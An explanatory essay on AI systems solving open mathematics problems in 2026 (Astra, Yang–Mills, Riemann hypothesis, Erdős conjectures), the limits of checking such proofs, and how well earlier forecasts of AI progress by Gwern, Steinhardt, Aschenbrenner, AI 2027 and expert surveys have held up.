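On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced new results on ten problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes them as problems on which nobody had improved the main result for at least a decade. One of the problems concerns error-correcting codes, which protect data sent over a noisy connection. Two strings of bits are harder to confuse if they differ in many places, and mathematicians want to know how many strings can all differ from one another in at least a given number of places. An internal version of Astra found exponentially better bounds on that number.

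People chose the problems, the model found the arguments, and people then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts. The model also translated each argument into Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. None of the ten Lean proofs contains an unproven step, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). At OpenAI's prices for GPT-5.6 Sol, the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000.

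That price appears to cover only the successes. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had also tried other major problems without success (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). According to the same post, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable soon proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. Knowing that a problem has a solution helps, but this suggests that released models already had some of the ability and nobody had asked them the right question.

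In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. It also disclosed that an internal model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. If each group answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of them. Each solution took an average of three hours of computing, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*.

Some old problems can be solved by combining known ideas. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) classes some of the methods behind the October results as new and others as combinations of known ones. The methods it classes as new include one that uses blurred observations of where electrons are to study how many an atom can hold. By contrast, a result about performing computations with fluid flows combines three existing constructions.

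### A test with a fixed budget

Tao observed in a 2026 lecture that most evidence of this kind didn't come from controlled experiments. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a controlled experiment. They selected 68 open conjectures, most of them from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose problems that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean without human help, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt.

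A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable solved none. People hadn't solved any of them, often after decades of work, so 3% is not a low score by human standards. Astra solved the same two conjectures in all ten attempts that Adamczewski and Bloom ran on them under various conditions, which suggests that its lead over the other models wasn't just luck.

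The main run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved three more problems, which raised the total cost to over $220,000, or $44,000 per solution. One of the three was a question Erdős raised in 1931 about sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. He conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

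These scores may understate the model's mathematical ability, because it had to write each proof in Lean, whose library lacks some standard results. Even so, Astra failed on 63 of the conjectures, including 56 that it attempted at least twice.

### Yang–Mills theory

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Its predictions agree extremely well with experiments, but nobody had proved that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of both this and the "mass gap", which means that the lightest particle in the theory has mass. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that pure Yang–Mills theory, which leaves out matter particles, is well defined. The mass gap remained unproved.

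The model built on a human strategy. Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University had developed the underlying techniques in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, says he thinks ten researchers like Balaban would have solved it by the 1990s.

Checking the proof took weeks. OpenAI's timeline, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, dates the written proof to 9 September and the completed Lean version, which is about a million lines long, to 16 October. A computer could confirm that the proof was valid, but five outside experts had to determine whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that the formal theorem was initially "a bit too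 weak" to show this. They devised stronger tests, and the proof passed.

The mathematical physicist Peter Woit disputes that this result is half of the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official problem statement excludes this kind of existence proof unless it also establishes other properties of the theory, such as the mass gap. The theorem is a real advance, but it relied on decades-old human ideas, and human experts had to explain exactly what had been proved.

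### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis that implies prime numbers are spread along the number line as evenly as possible. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of it on 20 November 2026 after six weeks of work with Claude, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. He replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he credits Claude with the crucial steps and says that near the end it "far outpaced" him.

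Claude's written draft was more than 250,000 pages long, so Alpöge released only the 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to this statement, and several separately written programs accepted the proof.

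This was a joint achievement, so we can't tell from it what Claude would have done alone. Alpöge supplied the overall approach, and he had won the leading American prize for young mathematical researchers, as Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* recounts. Two versions of Claude Fable working alone solved none of the 68 Erdős conjectures, but they had only 72 hours and $300 for each conjecture, and Alpöge may have used a stronger model.

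### Why mathematics moved first

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can mark many answers right or wrong. A model can also fail on thousands of problems without using up materials or waiting for equipment.

Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, which applies fixed logical rules. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Reviews by language models are less dependable. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro drafted and then repaired. Three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong with the repaired version, but OSVerify, a proof-checking system, found an error that invalidated it. OSVerify also found a significant mistake in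 each of eleven OpenAI papers, although their main conclusions still held.

Lean can check a proof, but it can't check whether a paper describes the same proof. In September, OpenAI solved another of the Clay Institute's prize problems by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The work took 88 hours and 10,000 AI agents, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof didn't match the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

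Ease of checking doesn't fully explain the unevenness. Software is fairly easy to test, but Lee found that GPT-6 Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering while setting the record in mathematics. One reason may be that tests cover only the cases their writer thought of, whereas a proof covers every case. Companies may also have put different amounts of effort into the two subjects.

### Proteins and slower evidence

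In biology, a computer often can't check the answer, so results need laboratory tests. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task for which biologists usually use specialised models. The proteins had to bind to a chosen target molecule, as many drugs must. Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose candidates, and laboratory tests then showed evidence of binding for five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

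If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory would need to test 26 to have a 95% chance of at least one success. This makes the model useful even though about eight designs in nine fail. But someone has to make and test every protein, and if each round took two weeks, a team could complete only 26 rounds a year. Binding is also an early step, because a protein that binds may still be unstable or harmful in the body.

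Better prediction is therefore weaker evidence of progress in biology than in mathematics. Larger versions of an earlier, specialised OpenAI protein model, trained on more data, had predictably lower loss and higher benchmark scores. But OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* says that such computer tests are often of limited value because it is unclear whether gains on them carry over to real use.

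In HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the physicist Kevin Goldstein says that experiments cannot easily reach the energies relevant to quantum gravity. Vishnu Jejjala, also a physicist, accepts that models can carry out long technical arguments when the target is fixed, but considers choosing the right physical principles a fundamentally different task.

Historians and literary scholars usually can't settle a question with a proof checker or a decisive experiment. They judge interpretations by argument and may disagree for decades, so a model has no quick, reliable score to learn from. In METR's November tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is some indirect evidence of this difficulty.

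### Understanding and credit

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks, because a solution is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

The Riemann proof is an extreme example. Alpöge says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense". The experts who accepted the Yang–Mills theorem didn't claim to fully understand its 1,147-page written proof. When people prove a theorem themselves, at least one of them can normally explain why it is true.

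Mathematicians have absorbed some shorter AI proofs much faster. In May 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI lists five papers by mathematicians that followed from this work. Bloom also found a more natural way to understand Astra's solution to the 1931 problem, using lattices. AI proofs can therefore lead to understanding, but people have so far done much of the work of interpreting them.

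Disputes over credit make it harder to tell how much the models invented, because a result that seems entirely new may take its main idea from a paper that the model didn't cite. Some researchers said that OpenAI's August results used published ideas without properly acknowledging them, according to Al Bayan's *«أوبن إيه آي» تكشف مئات النتائج الرياضية الجديدة*. Douglas and colleagues made the same complaint about the Yang–Mills proof.

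Mathematicians and companies also disagree about who should be named as the author. More than 2,100 mathematicians had signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans, when Columbia News published *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. OpenAI argued in August that naming a human author for an AI's proof would be misleading. It signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). OpenAI said it would seek no academic credit for its October results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

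### Solving problems and choosing them

The proofs show that the best models can sometimes do one part of research, solving a precise mathematical problem, even after specialists have failed for decades. In October 2026, 30 expert reviewers for First Proof (2026) graded AI solutions to ten research problems known to have answers of at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36, and ProofCouncil, a more elaborate system built on it, solved nine for $1,888. The evidence on writing up research is less favourable. Only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, and the reviewers found the explanations generally weak.

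People had already stated these problems, so the results hardly test whether models can choose a good problem. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is the harder part of much mathematical research. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it much harder to discover the statement of a crucial lemma (an intermediate result) than to prove it.

By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine, but a contribution can be modest. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) describes AI's role in unusual detail. The mathematicians developed the main ideas themselves, although they found conversations with ChatGPT about existing tools extremely helpful. In the final stages, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol proved seven technical lemmas and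 propositions. The team had its main ideas by February 2026, before these two models existed, so a project that had the models from the start might divide the work differently.

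## How forecasts about later models have fared

Most forecasts about language models lack a date or a measure of success, so nobody can score them. A few of the best-known forecasts are precise enough to compare with what models could do by December 2026.

### Bets made before GPT-4

Gwern set out the scaling hypothesis in an essay in May 2020, the month OpenAI published GPT-3. Its strong form holds that once developers have a network design that keeps improving with size, training larger versions on more data is enough to produce more sophisticated behaviour. Gwern gave no timetable. Larger models did keep improving, as Gwern predicted, but the reasoning models of 2024 came from a new training method applied to an old base model.

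Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern predicted the next two years item by item, and has since added notes on the results. Gwern correctly predicted that making models reason in writing would keep producing large gains, and a tentative guess that automated theorem proving was close to a sudden advance looks very good in hindsight. The miss Gwern considers most important was expecting the technology giants to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT's success panicked them into doing so. Gwern also expected continual learning to come naturally with scale, but it is still not in practical use.

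Shortly before GPT-4 came out, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist predicted in *gpt-4 prediction* that "it won't be very useful, and won't see much practical use". The blogger expected that, for at least a year, businesses would use it for roughly the same things as GPT-3, and in roughly the same amounts. nostalgebraist argued that nobody yet knew how to use such models, and compared OpenAI to a company that had discovered nuclear fission and was selling it through a panel of thousands of mysterious knobs.

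In the post, nostalgebraist wrote that either the prediction or OpenAI's projection of dramatic revenue growth in 2023 and 2024 would come true, but not both. OpenAI had reportedly projected revenue of about $1 billion for 2024. By the end of that year, its annualized revenue was about $5.5 billion, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. nostalgebraist was therefore wrong about how much people would use GPT-4, but less wrong about what they would use it for. The post's examples of a fundamentally new use were writing publishable novels and doing all the work of a junior programmer, and GPT-4 did neither within a year.

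*GPT-4 Predictions*, a forum post from early 2023, forecast that GPT-4 would score 78.9% on an exam-style test of 57 subjects. It started with a guess at GPT-4's training compute, used Chinchilla's formula to convert that into a loss of 1.87, and extended a straight line fitted to earlier models' losses and test scores. GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

Most of the error came from the post's guess that compute would be about 18 times GPT-3's, while later estimates put it at about 70 times. With 70 times the compute and 20 tokens per parameter, the same formula and line give about 87%. The line worked for one generation, but it can't hold for long because it passes 100% at a loss of about 1.77.

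### Steinhardt's model of 2030

In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt forecast what a large language model would be like in 2030. He measured how fast the relevant quantities had been growing, extrapolated them to 2030, and adjusted for likely slowdowns or speed-ups. He thought people usually forecast by adding reasonable-seeming improvements to the best current system, and that this underestimates progress in a fast-moving field.

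His estimate of how much work such a model could do shows the method:

1. One study projected about 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the largest training run of 2030, and forecasters on Metaculus expected about 2.3 × 10²⁷. Steinhardt took the geometric mean, about 10²⁸, which is 33,000 times GPT-3's compute.
2. The compute that trained GPT-3 could also have run it for the equivalent of 3,400 years of work at human speed.
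3. Under Chinchilla's rule, model size grows with the square root of compute. The amount of work that the training compute could buy therefore also grows with the square root, or about 180-fold. GPT-3 had been too large for its budget, and correcting for that multiplied the result by four, to 2.5 million years.
4. A shortage of good text could limit the growth to 8-fold, while training on generated text could raise it to 300-fold. Steinhardt settled on 1.8 million years, with a range from 0.4 to 10 million.

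The forecast that training runs will reach 10²⁸ FLOP by 2030 is on course. The largest runs of 2025 probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, so the forecast requires growth of about 2.5 times a year, and training compute has recently been growing faster than that.

Steinhardt's forecast for mathematics came true years early. He expected the 2030 model to be better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems. He gave it a 50% chance of proving more theorems, and proving them faster, than the median mathematics professor at a Californian university, given five picked at random from a combinatorics journal. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten research problems in October 2026, which suggests that it would have a good chance of winning such a contest. AI also won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, three years earlier than the Metaculus forecasters Steinhardt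 cited had expected.

He expected the 2030 model to run machine learning experiments and write them up by itself, while graduate students and scientists gave direction and judged the results. OpenAI's agents were already doing much of the model's share of this work by late 2026, though not yet reliably.

Steinhardt guessed that models would be able to work unattended for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or steer them. By December 2026, with four years left in the forecast period, models had done this only on some well-specified problems.

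He also correctly predicted that the work to change most would be tasks that use models' strengths, need no slow physical experiments, and either split into reliable parts or allow automatic checking. He named mathematics as the field that clearly meets all three conditions. One reader objected that he had left out the effect of AI on AI research, which would bring the abilities of his 2030 model sooner. METR's study of Anthropic supports that objection.

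### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant models that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He estimated that more hardware and better algorithms were each increasing effective compute about threefold a year, or about tenfold together. He expected effective compute to reach 1,000 to 1,000,000 times GPT-4's level in the four years after that model. He also expected further gains from "unhobbling", his term for teaching models to reason at length and use tools.

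GPT-4.5 appeared two years after GPT-4 and used about ten times as much compute, consistent with growth of half an order of magnitude a year. GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, so its improvement came from the part of his argument that he had not quantified. This is a weakness of the method, because a forecaster can count orders of magnitude correctly and still not know how much each one will improve a model.

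*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of Leopold Aschenbrenner's main predictions on evidence from mid-2026. Three were on track, two were open, two were too early to grade, and one, that openly available models would fade away, was clearly wrong. The deadline for his prediction about AI researchers is another year away.

### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI's leaders had been raising expectations for the company's next model for more than a year before GPT-5 launched. In June 2024 Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, compared GPT-4 to a smart high school student and said "PhD intelligence for specific tasks" was about a year and a half away. At the launch on 7 August 2025, Sam Altman said GPT-5 felt like talking to a PhD-level expert, whereas GPT-4 had felt like talking to a college student. OpenAI also presented GPT-5 as more human to talk to.

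Murati's forecast came true early, when o1 outscored people with doctorates on a set of graduate science questions that September. Altman's comparison was much broader. A doctorate requires completing a research project over several years, which GPT-5 could not do, so he was describing how its answers felt more than what it could accomplish.

GPT-5 disappointed many users. The software that chose between quick answers and longer reasoning failed for part of launch day, so people got worse answers than the model could give. Others missed the warmer tone of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed but soon restored for paying customers. Marcus called GPT-5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming.

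Yet GPT-5 was close to the measured trend. METR's January 2026 estimates put its time horizon at 1.8 times that of o3, which OpenAI had released 16 weeks earlier. The doubling time METR had published before the launch implied an increase of about 1.5 times over that period, and the faster rate it later estimated for models since 2023 implied about 1.8 times.

The disappointment with GPT-5 and METR's measurement can both be right, because they compare different things. People who followed AI closely compared GPT-5 with o3. GPT-5's time horizon was about 60 times as long as GPT-4's, but OpenAI had already released much of that gain in models with other names. Most users had hardly tried reasoning models. Altman said that the share of free users who used one on a given day rose from under 1% to 7% after the launch, so even then most people were not seeing the largest improvements. METR also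 measures software tasks, while many of the complaints were about tone, which can get worse even as a model gets better at programming.

The launch fitted Marcus's expectations better than most people's. In March 2024 he had predicted that the year would end with no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, and with no robust solution to models making things up. Both predictions held, although OpenAI announced o3 that December, with results that many considered a major advance. His record on forecasting models' achievements in mathematics is much worse. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who foresaw in July 2025 how far AI would get with open mathematical problems. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

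### AI 2027

On 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI fully automates programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. They based it on trend extrapolations, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but the scenario was always faster than their median forecasts.

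The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a good reputation. In 2021, before ChatGPT, he wrote an essay about what the world would look like in 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the essay's account of the following four years as somewhat garbled but basically reasonable. The blog's author helped write the new scenario, so this assessment is not independent.

The AI Futures Project has graded its *AI 2027* scenario several times. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion forecast. AI had sped up research less than the team expected.

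A forecast's grade can depend heavily on which curve the grader uses. The time horizon at 80% success, for example, had grown at 66% of the pace on the team's published graph. But that graph contained an error, and measured against a corrected curve from the same model, the time horizon had grown at 104% of the pace.

By August, the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, China had merged its AI projects into one national effort by then, but this had not happened. The biggest error was in how worried Americans would be about technology, as measured by the survey the team had chosen.

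In their November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's study of Anthropic to calculate that AI was making progress there 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That put this measure five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They all now thought that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

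That is a big revision to base largely on one report, especially since METR called its estimate of AI's share very uncertain. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction but put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought people should have revised their forecasts months earlier. Naam disagrees with the direction. He calls many of these forecasters' predictions "stunningly accurate", but argues that OpenAI's and Google's records of real work now fall further behind the scenario every month. The two sides rely on different measures, which diverged in 2026.

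### Surveys and panels

Surveys can show whether these forecasters were unusual. In early 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reported on a survey of 475 people, most of them researchers, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Nobody can score this forecast yet, because the survey set no deadline and experts still disagree about what would count as AGI. It is also unclear whether the reinforcement learning that followed counts as a current approach.

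AI Impacts, a research group, has asked a more specific question since 2016: when will there be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people? Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the median answers:

| Survey | Median date |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 2042 |

If researchers had been using the available evidence well, their revisions should have moved the date later about as often as earlier. All three revisions moved it earlier, which suggests that researchers had been underestimating progress. The median date is also unreliable. When the survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the median was 2098, 56 years later than for tasks, though the two questions sound nearly equivalent. Only about 10% of the researchers invited replied, and staff at the leading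 companies were probably underrepresented.

Researchers in the same survey made their worst forecasts about mathematics. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, the month the survey came out.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made between 20 April and 11 May by experts and by superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. It defines AGI as an affordable system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every desk job. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it came, expected it in 2050, while superforecasters said 2047.

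These panellists were too cautious about the near future. They expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier study by the institute, which found that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

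People who followed AI closely did better over a single year. A survey by the group AI Digest asked 421 of them, mostly early in their careers, to predict where things would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | When asked | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 41% |
| RE-Bench (1 is the human baseline) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
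| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% with o3) | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters expected very rapid progress, but they still predicted only half the actual revenue. The starting figure they were given was out of date, but that explains only part of the error, because tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion for the end of 2024 would have given only $19 billion. They also expected public concern about technology to rise about three times as high as it did. Those who thought machines would outperform people at everything by 2030 predicted the next year about as accurately as those who expected it later.

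### Revising in public

Ajeya Cotra came third among those 421 forecasters, and she too underestimated progress in 2026. On 14 January she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. She had started from the long-run trend, which implied slightly less than 20 hours, and added a little because recent growth looked faster.

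Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, half of Cotra's forecast with ten months left in the year. Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative", and raised her guess to more than 100 hours. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally because its margin of error was enormous. She put more weight on the model having solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once.

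It is hard to say whether Cotra's revised forecast was right, because by May METR could no longer measure such long horizons reliably. She had anticipated this problem. She also doubted whether the measure would still make sense at that length, because most projects that take months consist of shorter tasks that a team can share out.

In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, August 2026), she scored ten other predictions from the January post. For each of five fields, she had named an easier milestone with about an 80% chance of being reached by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Overall, models were reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. They had solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and Claude had finished two Pokémon games. Progress on making short films was roughly on schedule.

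The hard task in mathematics was to write a paper from scratch that a top journal could publish. Cotra first thought models had done it, because they had settled more than a dozen open questions. Others replied that the models couldn't explain their results well enough to write such a paper, and she changed the score to ambiguous.

### What forecasters got right and wrong

The most accurate forecasters projected an existing score forward by a year or one model generation. Their errors came largely from choosing the wrong trend. Todd, grading his own forecasts, says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the faster rate continued.

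Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, but it looks negligible. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of his fellow panellists predicted. The best model had scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Company leaders, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. Some enthusiasts' predictions were too early by a similar margin. One user of X predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks this as false because the best score was 37.2%. Claude Fable 5.2 came within a point of 75% in November 2026.

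These records probably make forecasters look better at predicting AI's progress in research than they are. Cotra notes that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. Hardly anyone made a dated, measurable forecast about how well models would choose research questions, where progress has been slowest.

Even fewer forecasts about conversation can be scored, and one of the clearest was wrong. *GPT-4 Predictions*, which also made the exam forecast, extrapolated how often people could tell a model's text from a person's and concluded that GPT-4's writing could be indistinguishable from human writing. When Zhao and colleagues later tested short answers, people could pick out GPT-4's fairly well. The extrapolation used base models, and post-training had since given the chatbots a recognisable style.

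Loss also seems to be a poor guide to writing quality. In November 2026, a few days after Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, Zvi's *AI #196* still described AI systems as "remarkably bad" at writing. Cotra's predictions about organising events, which takes weeks of dealing with people, were also among the slowest to come true. She had given AI an 80% chance of planning a child's birthday party for about 20 guests by the end of 2026, but in August she still couldn't find a clear case of an AI doing this.
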